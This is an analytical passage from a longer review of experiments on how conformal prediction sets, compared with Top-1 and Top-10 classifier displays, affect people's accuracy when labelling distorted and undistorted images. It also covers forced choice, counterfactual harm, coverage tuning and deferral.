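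People with the set looked elsewhere for answers barely more often on distorted images, even though the sets there were almost twice as long on average, which suggests that long sets did not simply warn people off the classifier. They also kept to the display more than people with the Top-10 list did. Part of that difference comes from list length, since an answer that someone reaches independently is more likely to be among 38 labels than among ten. But reliance also followed coverage. It fell most for the Top-10 display, which omitted the right label more often on distorted images, and least for the set, which did not. We would expect this pattern if people left a list mainly when they couldn't find a label that matched the picture.

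A long set might still reduce trust in its first label without reducing trust in the set as a whole. People would then keep choosing from the set but pick its first label less often. This version of the trust explanation fits the results on easy distorted images, where choosing any other label was always a mistake. Picking the first label less often would also help people on hard images, where that label was usually wrong. To test this explanation, researchers would need to compare how often people choose the first label when the same image is shown with a longer or a shorter set. Zhang and colleagues did not vary length in that way.

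Participants' descriptions of their strategies give little sign that they used length as a signal. None of the researchers' 17 categories of strategy is about the length of the list. Among the 26 people who were given the set and reported trusting its predictions, half said they focused on the top suggestions, which is the opposite of what a warning about the top label should produce. But the researchers asked an open question about strategy, and people can respond to the length of a list without mentioning it.

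### How a list can suppress people's own search

People can also trust a display too much by assuming that it must contain the answer. The clearest evidence comes from the ten hard distorted images with longer sets. The Top-10 list lacked the right label for eight of them, and on those eight, people shown the list found the right label at most 38% of the time. Unaided people found it 52% of the time across all ten images.

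The true figure is probably lower, because the 38% assumes that people never chose the right label when it was listed. If $s$ is how often they did choose it and $r$ how often they found it when it was not listed, their overall accuracy of 30.1% gives

$$0.301 = 0.2\,s + 0.8\,r$$

If people chose the right label half the time when it was listed, as they seem to have done on the other hard distorted images, $r$ would be 0.25. If they always chose it, $r$ would be 0.13. An $r$ of 0.25 implies that the lists made people miss about half of the right answers they would otherwise have found.

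This comparison assumes that the eight images without the right label were about as recognizable as all ten. Zhang and colleagues don't publish accuracy for single images, but even if every unaided person had recognized the other two, unaided accuracy on these eight would have been 40%, slightly above the maximum of 38% with the Top-10 display. If the eight images were typical, the gap would be at least 14 points. Statistical uncertainty in the two averages could erase a 2-point gap, but not the gap for typical images.

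A single wrong label hurt accuracy less. The Top-1 label was right for one of the same ten images, and people's overall accuracy of 40.9% implies that they found the right label for 34% to 45% of the rest. People with the Top-1 display were also much more likely to report searching the tree of categories. One wrong label is probably easy to dismiss if it doesn't match the picture, and the person then has to look elsewhere. Ten wrong labels are more likely to include one that seems close enough.

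This makes the set's result on these images harder to interpret. People with the set were right about as often as people with no display. They may have taken the length of the list, which averaged 91 labels, as a sign that the classifier was unreliable, then ignored the list and worked out the answer themselves. Or they may have relied on the list as heavily as others relied on the Top-10 display, but with less harm because the right label was nearly always in it. Both explanations fit the same accuracy. The published data on how many people chose a label from the set can't distinguish between them, because a right answer reached independently would usually have been in the set too.

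A warning alone can't explain the result on the hard distorted images with shorter sets. The top label was always wrong for these images, and people who responded to a warning by ignoring the classifier would have been right about 24% of the time, like those with no display. People who saw the set were right 45% of the time. A list of 30 labels may have discouraged some of them from accepting the first one, but to do that much better than people with no display, they must have found right answers in the rest of the list.

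## Fourth explanation: the pattern depends on which images and displays are compared

The explanations so far concern what people do with a prediction set. Part of the pattern could instead come from how the researchers sorted the photographs and what they compared the sets with. If so, using other photographs or displays could shrink or reverse the pattern.

### Sorting images by the classifier's score

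Under Zhang and colleagues' cut-off, the true label of every easy image had a softmax score of at least 0.487. The scores for an image add up to 1, so a label that scores above 0.5 must be the top label. A wrong label can therefore outrank the true one on an easy image only if the true label scores between 0.487 and 0.5, and this did not happen for any of the 40 easy images in the experiment.

On these images, a longer list could therefore only add wrong labels. The set could have outperformed the Top-1 display only if people had rejected a correct label more often when they saw it alone than when they had to find it in a list. On hard images, the cut-off puts the Top-1 display at a disadvantage, because a true label that scores below 0.487 is often not the top label.

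Sorting images by whether the classifier's top label is right can produce the pattern even when the images are equally difficult for people. Suppose people find 100 photographs equally difficult, and a classifier's top label is right for 50 of them by luck. A researcher calls those 50 easy and the rest hard. People who see only the top label and always accept it score 100% on the easy photographs and 0% on the hard ones. Other people see a list of ten labels that always includes the right one, and they pick it 60% of the time on both sets. The people who see a single label therefore score 40 points higher on the "easy" photographs and 60 points lower on the "hard" ones, although the two sets differ only in whether the classifier's top label happened to be right.

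A real classifier's successes aren't luck, but a developer still can't sort new photographs this way without knowing the right labels. To show one label for easy images and a set for hard ones, the developer would need some other sign of difficulty, such as the top label's score or the number of labels in the set.

Zhang and colleagues first considered setting the cut-off between easy and hard images at the median loss of all undistorted images, but the classifier was so accurate that most easy images would have had one-label sets, so they used the median among images with longer sets. They kept the same cut-off for distorted images because a classifier's loss can be a misleading sign of difficulty on unfamiliar inputs. They wanted easy images to see whether people accept confident predictions, and hard images to see whether people correct or reject doubtful predictions. Although these aims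 are reasonable, they don't make the comparison a neutral test of which display is better.

But the cut-off can't explain the whole loss on easy images. The Top-10 list and the set both contained the right label for every easy distorted image, yet people did about six points worse with the set.

### Which photographs the experiment included

Because a singleton set is so similar to a Top-1 display, how much worse prediction sets do than Top-1 on easy images depends on how many singletons the experiment included. Of the 25,000 undistorted test images, 13,428 were easy and had a singleton, and about 5,500 were easy and had a longer list, so about 71% of the easy ones had a singleton. (The earlier count of 16,390 easy images leaves out those in the longer-set group.)

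In the experiment, at most 30% of the easy undistorted images had a singleton. Half of these images came from the longer-set group, which had no singletons. In the other half, the sets averaged 2.6 labels and none had more than five, so at most six in ten could be singletons. By the same reasoning, at most five of the 20 easy distorted images had a singleton, compared with almost half of all easy distorted images in the test collection.

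If people do as well with a singleton as with a Top-1 display, the set's ten-point disadvantage on easy distorted images would shrink to between five and seven points in a natural mix. But people may do worse with singletons, which came without a score. If they did equally well, the disadvantage should also have been smaller in the half of the images that included singletons, but Zhang and colleagues found similar results in both halves.

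The choice of unfamiliar images mostly favored the sets. The researchers wanted distortions that would make the fixed displays less accurate and the sets longer, and they applied them at full strength because human vision copes well with minor changes. For the five distortions the researchers chose out of 15, the sets contained the right label 6 to 17 percentage points more often than the Top-10 lists. For the other ten, the sets' lead averaged about three points, although they were one point behind for changes in brightness and contrast.

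The particular photographs widened the gap further. Zhang and colleagues don't report overall coverage for the hard distorted images in their collection, but it can be estimated from their counts and coverage figures for each distortion. The table gives the estimated share of these images for which each display contained the right label.

| Hard distorted images | Top-1 | Top-10 | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
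| The 20 in the experiment | 5% | 40% | 90% |
| All in the test collection (estimate) | 19% | 58% | 71% |

The set's coverage was 50 points higher than the Top-10 list's in the experiment, but only about 13 points higher in the collection. Based on the earlier estimates of how often people find the right label when a display does or doesn't contain it, a 13-point lead in coverage would raise accuracy by about four points. On these images, accuracy was actually 15 points higher on average with the set than with the Top-10 list.

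With only 20 images, some of this difference could be due to chance. The selection method may also have contributed, because the researchers mainly chose images whose sets were close to the median length for their group. This left out many hard images with unusually short sets, which are the most likely to miss the right label.

About 71% of the distorted images in the collection were hard, but only half of those in the experiment were. This put the sets at a disadvantage because it gave extra weight to easy images, on which they did worse than the Top-10 list. If both the mix of easy and hard images and the coverage had matched the collection, the sets and the Top-10 list would probably have performed about equally well on distorted images overall.

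### Scores and list length

The Top-10 list showed softmax scores and the prediction set did not, and this difference alone could produce the pattern. On easy images, the right label had a score of at least 0.49, so the scores clearly indicated it. On the hard distorted images, a wrong label nearly always had the highest score. People should therefore do better with scores than without them on the easy images and worse on the hard ones, whether or not the list varies in length.

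To separate the two, researchers would have to test a Top-10 list without scores or a prediction set with scores. Zhang and colleagues included scores to compare sets against the usual way of presenting predictions rather than an improved version. They suggest that a later study could compare sets against fixed displays that show recalibrated scores.

The length of the fixed list also mattered. Over the 16 images that each participant labeled, the sets averaged about 34 labels, more than three times as many as the Top-10 list. A fixed list of 34 labels would have matched that average and would probably have contained the right label for many more of the hard distorted images than the Top-10 list did. The experiment therefore shows that sets can beat a much shorter fixed list on such images, but not that people benefit from the variation in the sets' length.

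Conformal prediction needs labeled images for calibration, 25,000 in this case. A developer could instead use those images to train a better classifier, an option the experiment did not include. Zhang and colleagues think the advantages of prediction sets are small enough that this may sometimes be the better choice.

### Ten photographs per group

The statistical model had no term for differences between the ten photographs in each group. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows that ignoring differences between items, or between people, can seriously bias an analysis.

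More participants can't solve this problem. Suppose the advantage of one display over another varies between images with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $m$ images and $N$ answers per display, the standard error of the average advantage is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{N}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are people's accuracy with the two displays. The second term shrinks as people give more answers, but the first shrinks only with more images.

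Coverage alone gives a rough estimate of $\sigma$. On the hard distorted images with shorter sets, the set contained the right label for nine of the ten images, and the Top-10 list contained it for six. The earlier estimates suggest that seeing the right label raised a person's chance of choosing it by about 32 points. If the set had an advantage of 32 points on three images and none on the other seven, $\sigma$ would be about 15 points.

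With ten images and 450 answers per display, the standard error is then about 5.8 points. The set's 8.8-point lead over the Top-10 list has a 95% interval from about −3 to 20, so it may not hold for other photographs of the same kind. The set's 21-point lead on images with longer sets and its 28-point lead over the Top-1 display on images with shorter sets are large enough to hold. If the displays' effects vary as much on easy distorted images, the set's ten-point deficit against the Top-1 display is also large enough to hold, but its six-point deficit against the Top-10 display is not.

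Simonsohn (2025) argues in *Stimulus Plots* that five to ten images can be more than enough for an experiment in many situations. In Simonsohn's view, researchers should choose materials mainly to ensure that any effect has the cause they propose, not to represent all the materials they might have used. They should also publish the result for each item, because an average can hide large differences. In one study Simonsohn reanalyzed, people judged whether it was acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing. The average over 20 pairs of stories showed the predicted effect, but nearly half of the pairs did not.

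The same analysis could be useful for the labeling experiment, since about 45 people per display labeled each distorted photograph. If coverage explains the set's lead, the lead should come almost entirely from photographs whose correct label was missing from the Top-10 list. A plot with one point per photograph would show whether it does.

Zhang and colleagues used 80 images so that their results would not depend on a very small selection. This improved on an earlier study by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, in which 30 people all saw the same 18 images. Cresswell and colleagues criticize the earlier study because its researchers picked images for which the top label was wrong and the set contained the right one. But this was also nearly true of Zhang and colleagues' ten hard distorted images with shorter sets. The top label was wrong for all ten, and the set contained the right label for nine.

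### A trial with matched coverage

The trial by Cresswell and colleagues differs from the labeling experiment on most of these points. In each of the three tasks, 50 people had no help, 50 saw a Top-3 list, and 50 saw a RAPS prediction set.

To match the two kinds of list on coverage, the researchers measured how often the Top-3 list missed the right label on each task's calibration data, then used that error rate as the target for the sets. Neither display included softmax scores or showed which label the classifier ranked first. The remaining differences were that the sets varied in length and were shorter on average.

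The object task used the 20 most common labels in ObjectNet, a collection of photos of household items taken from deliberately awkward angles. The emotion task had ten possible labels and the names task had 20. Each person did 20 practice trials and then 50 test trials (100 in the object task). The items came at random from test collections of 1,030 to 2,620 items, so the results don't depend on a few hand-picked examples.

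Participants could choose a label outside the classifier's list, and they saw the correct answer after every trial. They also saw the coverage rate, worded in the emotion task as "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the listed labels. Strictly, this wording is the misreading described earlier, because the 92% is an average over many sets.

In the table, $p$ is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of help were equally good. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation among people. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

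| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's top label correct | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Right label in Top-3 list | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Right label in set | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average set length | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Top-3 better than no help | p = 0.1, d = 0.3 | p < 0.0001, d = 0.8 | p = 0.003, d = 0.6 |
| Set better than no help | p < 0.0001, d = 0.8 | p < 0.0001, d = 1.0 | p < 0.0001, d = 1.0 |
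| Set better than Top-3 | p = 0.01, d = 0.5 | p = 0.02, d = 0.4 | p = 0.0008, d = 0.7 |
| Answers chosen from Top-3 list | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| Answers chosen from set | 95% | 92% | 99% |

People were more accurate with sets than with Top-3 lists on all three tasks. The sets contained the right label slightly less often, so higher coverage can't explain this advantage.

The evidence is fairly strong. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for the sets, but doubling the p-values would still leave all three comparisons between sets and Top-3 lists below 0.05. Fisher's method, which combines the results of independent tests, gives a joint p-value of about 0.00002. The researchers registered their plans in advance and made two changes. They replaced a collection of tweets that turned out to contain many non-English sentences, and they used a simpler statistical test than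 planned.

That test treats each person's total score as one observation. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) studied whether sets help some groups more than others in a follow-up, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. They warn that direct comparisons can look too certain when people answer many times and items differ in difficulty, and they used a model that allows for correlation among each person's answers. The problem is less serious in the original trial than in the labeling experiment, because each person in the trial saw a different random selection of items, so the variation between people's scores includes some of the variation between items.

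Cresswell and colleagues also compared how often people chose an answer from the list with how often the list contained the right one. With the sets, the two rates differed by no more than about a percentage point. People relied on the Top-3 lists more than the stated coverage justified, by three points in the object task, two in the emotion task and one in the names task. The researchers suggest that variable length may help people see when to trust a list. The differences are small, though, and may partly come from list length, as in the labeling experiment.

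People were more accurate than the classifier's top label in the object task, with every kind of help and even with none, but they were less accurate than it in the other two tasks, even with a set. The trial had no group that saw only the top label, so it can't show whether a set is better than a single label.

### Longer sets and a weaker classifier

After the main trial, Cresswell and colleagues recruited another 150 people to test why the sets had worked. In the emotion task, they kept the same classifier and target coverage but used less suitable settings for RAPS, including a higher temperature. This raised the average set size from 2.49 labels to 2.77. People were right 59.1% of the time with the original sets, 56.9% with the larger ones and 55.4% with Top-3 lists.

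This order fits the idea that shorter sets are better at the same coverage. But the 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of set could easily be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 or 1.3 points. The more informative breakdown by length shows that people did about equally well under both settings when sets were the same length. The larger setting lowered average accuracy because it produced fewer singletons, on which people were most accurate.

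For the second test, the researchers replaced the classifier in the object task with a weaker one, whose top label was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. Coverage fell by a similar amount for the Top-3 lists and the sets. People with sets did much better with the stronger classifier, while people with Top-3 lists gained less from it. A stronger classifier produces more single-label sets, but a Top-3 list still includes two wrong labels even when the classifier gives one label almost all the probability.

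Cresswell and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance and do not claim that its results are statistically significant. The same is true of their finding that the sets helped most, compared with either alternative, on items whose set contained only one label. That finding appears to be the opposite of the pattern in the labeling experiment.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The two experiments made different comparisons on easy images. When Cresswell and colleagues' classifier was confident, people shown a set usually saw one label, while people shown the fixed display saw three. When Zhang and colleagues' classifier gave the right label a high score, people shown a set often saw many labels, while one of the fixed displays showed only one label. The table lists comparisons in which the fixed display always or nearly always contained the right answer.

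| Inputs | Labels in set | Labels in fixed display | More accurate with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with singleton sets, three tasks | 1 | 3 | Set |
| Easy distorted photographs | 17 on average | 1 | Fixed display |
| Easy distorted photographs | 17 on average | 10 | Fixed display |
| Hard undistorted photographs, shorter sets | 8 on average | 10 | Set |

In each row, people did better with the shorter display. The extra labels in the longer display are almost all wrong, so a one-label set beats three labels, just as one label beats a set of 17. The two experiments therefore agree on easy inputs, where the sets' success depends on how often they contain just one label.

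The exception is the half of the easy distorted photographs that had shorter sets. On these, people seem to have done worse with about five labels than with the Top-10 list, perhaps because the sets lacked scores. Cresswell and colleagues showed no scores with either display, which may be one reason the shorter list did better so consistently in their trial.

On hard inputs, the experiments differ in how much a set could improve on a fixed list. The Top-3 lists missed the right label for only 2% to 6% of items, so even a perfect set could have corrected very few answers by including it. On the hard distorted photographs, the Top-10 lists missed it for 60%. In their follow-up, Cresswell and colleagues cite the original trial as evidence that set length influences accuracy more than coverage does. That result is to be expected in a trial that held coverage nearly constant, but it may not apply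 where a fixed list misses the right answer more than half the time.

The experiments also differ in whether the same items were hard for people and classifiers. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people with no help did worse on items that received longer sets, so long sets usually appeared on items where people also needed help. On the hard distorted photographs, people with no help did better on items that received longer sets.

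### What unfamiliarity adds

Cresswell and colleagues drew their test items from the same distribution as their calibration data. Sets can therefore beat fixed lists when the inputs haven't changed since calibration. The object task's classifier wasn't trained on ObjectNet's awkwardly angled photographs, so they were unfamiliar in one sense, but calibrating on other ObjectNet photographs kept coverage at 94%. The labeling experiment, with its distorted images, is closer to what happens when inputs change in a way the developer didn't expect.

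Its results give little sign that sets help more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones when both are hard. On hard images with shorter sets, people did 9.7 points better with the set than with the Top-10 list for undistorted photographs, and 8.8 points better for distorted ones. The causes may differ, since better coverage can explain only the advantage on distorted photographs. Still, if sets were especially helpful on unfamiliar inputs, that advantage should have been the larger of the two.

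Distortion had a much clearer effect on how many images were hard. By the researchers' cut-off, about 24% of the undistorted test images were hard, compared with about 71% of images with the five distortions. Distortion also made the fixed lists miss the right label more often. These changes could make sets more useful on unfamiliar inputs even if people use them in the same way. The advantage would then depend on the kind of distortion, and for most of the 15 distortions the sets included the right label only slightly more often than a Top-10 list.

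Unfamiliarity might also change how people behave, for example if they become more cautious when they can see that a photograph is blurred. The labeling experiment can't separate this effect from the other differences because its distorted and undistorted groups contained different photographs. A better test would show some people a distorted photograph and others the same photograph undistorted, and compare only cases where the displays were equally likely to contain the right answer.

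Zhang and colleagues propose two related experiments. One would use distortions that reduce the sets' coverage by different amounts, to test whether long sets still help when they often miss the right label. The other would make images harder for the classifier but not for people. Hullman and colleagues also call for research on how well people notice input changes that a model misses. They caution against using any single experiment to decide which coverage level or conformal method works best for people in general.

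## Testing the explanations by changing how the set is used

In the labeling experiment, people could ignore the prediction set, the coverage target was always 95%, and each person saw the same kind of display for every image. Other researchers have changed these conditions, and the four explanations predict different results for each change.

| Explanation | People must choose from the set | Sets built for human accuracy | One label or no advice for some inputs |
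|---|---|---|---|
| The set keeps the right answer | Can't help, and hurts where the set lacks the right label | Helps only if the sets contain the right label more often | No advice is better only where the display lacks the right label |
| A list changes the search | Helps, because people have fewer labels to consider | Helps by removing tempting wrong labels, even if coverage falls | One label helps on easy inputs |
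| Length tells people how far to trust the classifier | Hurts if people read the signal well, helps if they read it badly | No effect through trust if people must choose from the set | Adds little, because long lists already make people cautious |
| Results depend on the images and displays | Helps on familiar inputs more than on unfamiliar ones | The best coverage level differs between groups of people and images | No advice helps only if people recognize the inputs with long sets |

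### Making people choose from the set

With coverage $c$, free choice gives an accuracy of $c\,s + (1-c)\,r$, as before, where $s$ and $r$ are the chances of finding the right label when the set contains it and when it doesn't. Forced choice makes $r$ zero and may change $s$ to a new value, $s_F$, so its effect is

$$A_{forced} - A_{free} = c\,(s_F - s) - (1-c)\,r$$

The first term is the gain from stopping people who would wrongly overrule the set. A person who sees {leopard, jaguar} but believes the animal is a cheetah has to reconsider, and may then choose correctly. The second term is the loss of correct answers from outside the set. If coverage is 90% and people find a missing label 20% of the time, forced choice lowers accuracy by two points through this term, so $s$ has to rise by at least 2.2 points to make up for it. Singletons are the extreme case, because the person has to give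 the set's only label and the classifier in effect makes the decision.

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* argues for forced choice because people then don't need to know when to trust the classifier. It tests this on simulated people, using records of how often real people confuse one label with another. Suppose people who see a cat say "cat" 80% of the time, "dog" 15% and "deer" 5%. If the set is {cat, deer}, the simulated person says "cat" with probability 0.80/0.85, or 94%.

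On a collection of small photographs with ten possible labels, people alone were right 94.7% of the time, and three classifiers were right 92.8% to 96.4%. Simulated people reached 98.7% to 99.0% with prediction sets and 96.7% to 98.0% with the best fixed-length lists. These gains depend on the assumption that when a wrong label is removed, the people who would have chosen it spread over the remaining labels in proportion to each label's popularity. In a harsher test, the researchers assumed that all of these people would move to other wrong labels in the set. The sets then helped only when they contained a single label, but many did because the classifiers were so accurate.

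*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* compared forced choice, where people could choose only from the set, with free choice, where they could also select "Other" and give any other label. In the study, 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers, labeling 1,200 noisy photographs using 16 labels such as "chair", "boat" and "dog". People were right 76.0% of the time without help, compared with 84.8% for the classifier.

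Forced choice gave higher accuracy at every coverage level that was competitive with the best one. The two versions became more alike at very low coverage targets, because many sets were empty and both versions let people choose from all 16 labels when that happened.

People with free choice missed more right labels inside the set than they found outside it, which the study gives as the reason forced choice helped. But this comparison overstates the benefit of forced choice, because many of those who missed the right label may have picked a wrong one from the same set, which they could still have done under forced choice. The rule could directly help only people who chose a label outside a set that contained the right one.

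The study does not compare forced and free choice by difficulty. All of its photographs, including the 120 used for calibration, had the same level of noise, so the sets should have had roughly the intended coverage. On unexpected inputs, coverage can fall, which makes forced choice more harmful.

The labeling experiment allows a rough estimate of how much accuracy people would gain and lose if they had to choose from the set. People with the set chose a label outside it for about 6% of distorted images. If forced choice had led them to the right label in half of those cases, it would have added about three points. If people find a label missing from the set about 17% of the time, as estimated earlier, forced choice would have lost less than one point in the experiment, where the sets omitted the right label for 5% of distorted images. Across the whole collection of images with the same distortions,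 the sets omitted it for about 20%, so the loss would be a little over three points, enough to cancel the gain.

### Counterfactual harm

Average accuracy can rise with prediction sets even though some people get answers wrong that they would have got right alone. Suppose a person labels 60 of 100 photographs correctly alone and 70 with the sets. Those 70 may include only 50 of the original 60, in which case the person gained 20 correct answers and lost 10.

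Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call such losses counterfactual harm. For each decision, harm is

$$\max\{0,\ R_{alone} - R_{set}\}$$

where $R_{alone}$ is 1 if the person would be right alone and 0 otherwise, and $R_{set}$ is the same for the person's answer with the set. Measuring harm directly would require the same person to make the same decision both with and without the set, as if for the first time.

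Straitouri and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that, when people must choose from the set, anyone who finds the right label in a long set would also find it in any shorter set that still contains it. Working alone is the same as choosing from a set of all the labels, so a shorter set can harm someone only by leaving out the right label. Average harm is then the share of cases in which the person would be right working alone and the set lacks the right label. A developer can calculate this from people's unaided answers before showing anyone a set.

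No experiment can confirm this assumption, because it concerns what one person would have done in two situations. An experiment can test a weaker version, that people are at least as accurate on average with the shorter set, even if some individuals do worse. This weaker assumption gives a range for harm instead of a single figure. In a hypothetical case, a person labels 76 of 100 photographs correctly without the set, and the set omits the right label for four of these. The set contains the right label for 20 of the 24 photographs that the person gets wrong. Average harm is then at least 4%, but could be as high as 24%.

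Under the stronger assumption, forced choice would do much more harm on the distorted photographs in the labeling experiment's test collection than on the undistorted ones. The sets missed the right label for an estimated 29% of the hard distorted photographs, and unaided people were right on about 38% of those they saw. If the sets' misses are unrelated to whether people are right, forced choice would remove a right answer in about 11% of cases. For undistorted photographs, with 95% coverage and 53% unaided accuracy, the figure is under 3%.

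Straitouri and colleagues also describe a way to keep average harm below a limit the user chooses. Their method identifies all the thresholds that meet the limit, and the developer can pick among them. They used people's answers from two earlier studies and found a trade-off between harm and accuracy. At one extreme, a set of every possible label does no harm but gives no help.

Free choice doesn't rule out harm, since the Top-10 lists in the labeling experiment still lowered accuracy on hard images with longer sets.

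### Choosing the coverage level that helps people most

A coverage target of 95% is a convention, and people may do better with a different target. Raising the error rate α makes the sets shorter and easier to choose from, but they leave out the right label more often. The best α balances these two effects.

With $m$ calibration images, the threshold can take only $m$ values, so a developer can estimate people's accuracy at each one and choose the value with the highest estimate, allowing for statistical error. In the simulations reported in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, accuracy rose with α up to the best value of α, then fell as α increased further. More accurate people did best with a lower α and therefore longer sets, presumably because they could choose well from a long list and had more to lose if the right label was missing.

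The large human study looked for the best α using people's real answers. Testing each value on its own would take many answers, so the study's method uses the same assumption as the estimate of harm. If someone finds the right label in a set of six, the method counts a success for every shorter set that still contains it. Missing the right label in a set of three that contains it counts as a failure for every longer set. The method can score 120 possible thresholds with about seven answers by always trying the middle of the remaining values. The α it found made people more accurate than the one based on simulated people.

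This is evidence from human participants that the coverage level matters. It also makes it harder to generalize from the labeling experiment, because a different coverage level might have changed how the set compared with the Top-1 and Top-10 displays.

### Leaving out the labels that confuse people

Even with the best α, the usual conformal methods always take labels from the top of the classifier's ranking. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* shows that skipping a highly ranked label can work better.

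In its example, labels A, B and C have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. When A is right, the person picks each label equally often. When B or C is right, the person picks the right label 60% of the time and A the other 40%. With all three labels in the set, the person is right 49% of the time. Because the person never confuses B with C, removing A makes them right whenever B or C is right, which is 60% of the time. Coverage falls from 100% to 60%, but accuracy rises by 11 points. No conformal method that follows the classifier's ranking can produce this set, because A ranks first and would have to be included before B or C.

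Finding the best set is computationally very hard in general, so the paper proposes a greedy method, which builds a set one label at a time. It estimates a person's accuracy with a set $S$ as

$$\hat g(S) = \sum_{y \in S} \hat p_y(x)\,\frac{C_{yy}}{\sum_{y' \in S} C_{y'y}}$$

where $\hat p_y(x)$ is the classifier's score for label $y$ and $C_{y'y}$ is how often people working alone answer $y'$ when the right label is $y$. The method first considers only the top label, then the top two, and so on through the whole ranking. Each time, it starts with an empty set and keeps adding the label that improves estimated accuracy most. It then uses the best set it has come across. By this estimate, the set is never worse than any conformal set based on the same ranking.

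The researchers tested the method on the same 1,200 photographs used in the large human study, at four noise levels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The "No help" figures come from real people, but the last three columns come from simulated people with the same pattern of confusions. For the two conformal methods, they used the α that gave the highest accuracy.

| Noise level | No help | Classifier's top label | Simple conformal score | RAPS | Greedy |
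|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 | 95.7 |
| 95 | 85.9 | 89.5 | 94.6 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| 110 | 77.1 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 91.4 | 92.5 |
| 125 | 60.3 | 79.2 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 87.4 |

All the sets helped more as the noise increased. With the greedy sets, the gain over no help grew from about 6 points to 27. Their advantage over the sets made with the simple conformal score was much smaller, at most 1.4 points. Better coverage doesn't explain this advantage, since the two kinds of set contained the right label about equally often at every noise level.

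Simulations with artificial data show more clearly that sets with higher coverage don't always make people more accurate. In one task, the greedy sets contained the right label 50% of the time, compared with 64% for sets built with the simple score, but simulated people were right slightly more often with the greedy sets (36.4% against 34.0%). In another, the greedy sets were longer overall but two to three times less likely to contain both the right label and the one that people most often mistook for it. A long set of implausible labels may therefore mislead people less than a short set that includes one plausible wrong label.

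The formula that chooses the greedy sets also determines how the simulated people behave, which favors the method. Compared with real people's answers at noise level 110, the simulation overestimated accuracy, although accuracy changed with α in much the same way in both. That comparison used conformal sets, so it doesn't show how real people would respond to greedy ones.

The method would also be hard to use in the labeling experiment. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of labels, so going from 16 labels to 1,000 would make it roughly 15 million times slower. The developer would also need to know how often people confuse each of a million pairs of labels, and blur or snow could change those rates.

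### Leaving some images to people

In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) first compared a single-label (Top-1) display with RAPS sets. With 15 people and the same 18 photographs for each display, accuracy was 76% with both. On the six photographs easiest for the classifier, people were right 90% of the time with one label and 87% with the set. On the hardest six, they were right 64% of the time with one label and 66% with the set. These differences are in the same direction as those in the labeling experiment, but they are small enough to be due to chance. People nonetheless rated their trust in the model at 8.0 out of 10 with sets and 5.9 with single labels.

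The researchers also tested deferral, in which the classifier gives no advice on some images and leaves them to the person. They trained the classifier with an extra "defer" output, which it learned to use for images that people were likely to label correctly. They calibrated the sets only on images that were not deferred, so the coverage guarantee still holds for those. They had considered deferring the images with the largest sets, but people might label those images poorly, and removing them would break the guarantee.

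Deferral also shortens the sets that people see. The classifier is more accurate on the calibration images that remain after deferral, so the sets need fewer labels to reach the same coverage. When the classifier deferred a fifth of the images, the average RAPS set shrank from 3.75 labels to 2.36.

In the second experiment, 60 people in two groups labeled 15 photographs, although a figure caption suggests that each group had only 15 people. One group saw ordinary RAPS sets. The other saw a shorter set for each of 12 photographs and, for the remaining three, a message that the classifier was unsure and did not want to mislead them. The researchers chose photographs that favored deferral. Both groups' sets contained the right label for all 12 photographs, but the ordinary sets lacked it for the three deferred ones.

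| Photographs | Ordinary sets | Shorter sets with deferral | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 67% | 76% | 0.002 |
| The 12 with a set in both groups | 81% | 88% | 0.058 |
| Easiest for the classifier | 87% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Hardest for the classifier | 55% | 67% | below 0.001 |

The gain on the 12 photographs accounts for about six points of the nine-point overall gain in accuracy. Coverage can't have caused it, because both groups' sets always included the right label. On these photographs, people with ordinary sets chose a wrong label from the set 19% of the time, compared with 6% for people with shorter sets. The difference in overall accuracy falls just short of statistical significance, but it fits the idea that extra labels give people more chances to make mistakes.

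On the three deferred photographs, people with ordinary sets chose a wrong label from the set 93% of the time, so at most 7% of their answers were right. The averages imply that people with no advice were right about 28% of the time, which is still poor but much better than with the misleading sets. The size of this effect is very uncertain because there were only three photographs, and the experiment can't separate the effect of removing the set from that of the message.

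### One label, a set or nothing

A developer could also apply a simple rule based on the length of the set, showing only the top label when the set is short, the whole set when it is longer, and nothing when it is very long. None of these experiments tested this rule, but the labeling results give some idea of what it might achieve.

Suppose the developer could sort the experiment's distorted images perfectly. People would see one label for easy images, a set for hard images with shorter sets, and nothing for hard images with longer sets. Their accuracy would be

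$$0.5 \times 89.6 + 0.25 \times 45.1 + 0.25 \times 52.2 \approx 69\%$$

compared with 63% if they always saw the set. Nearly all of the gain comes from showing one label on easy images. Withholding the longest sets adds only about 0.3 points, because people did about as well with those sets as with no display, although it would save them from reading 91 labels.

Set length doesn't separate easy images from hard ones this well, because some hard undistorted images also had fairly short sets. On these, people did about 19 points better with the set than with the top label alone. If replacing a short set with its top label loses 19 points on hard images and gains 10 on easy ones, it helps overall only when at least 65% of the images with short sets are easy. Images with single-label sets probably meet this threshold even when they are distorted, but the rule would change nothing for them because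 people already see only the top label.

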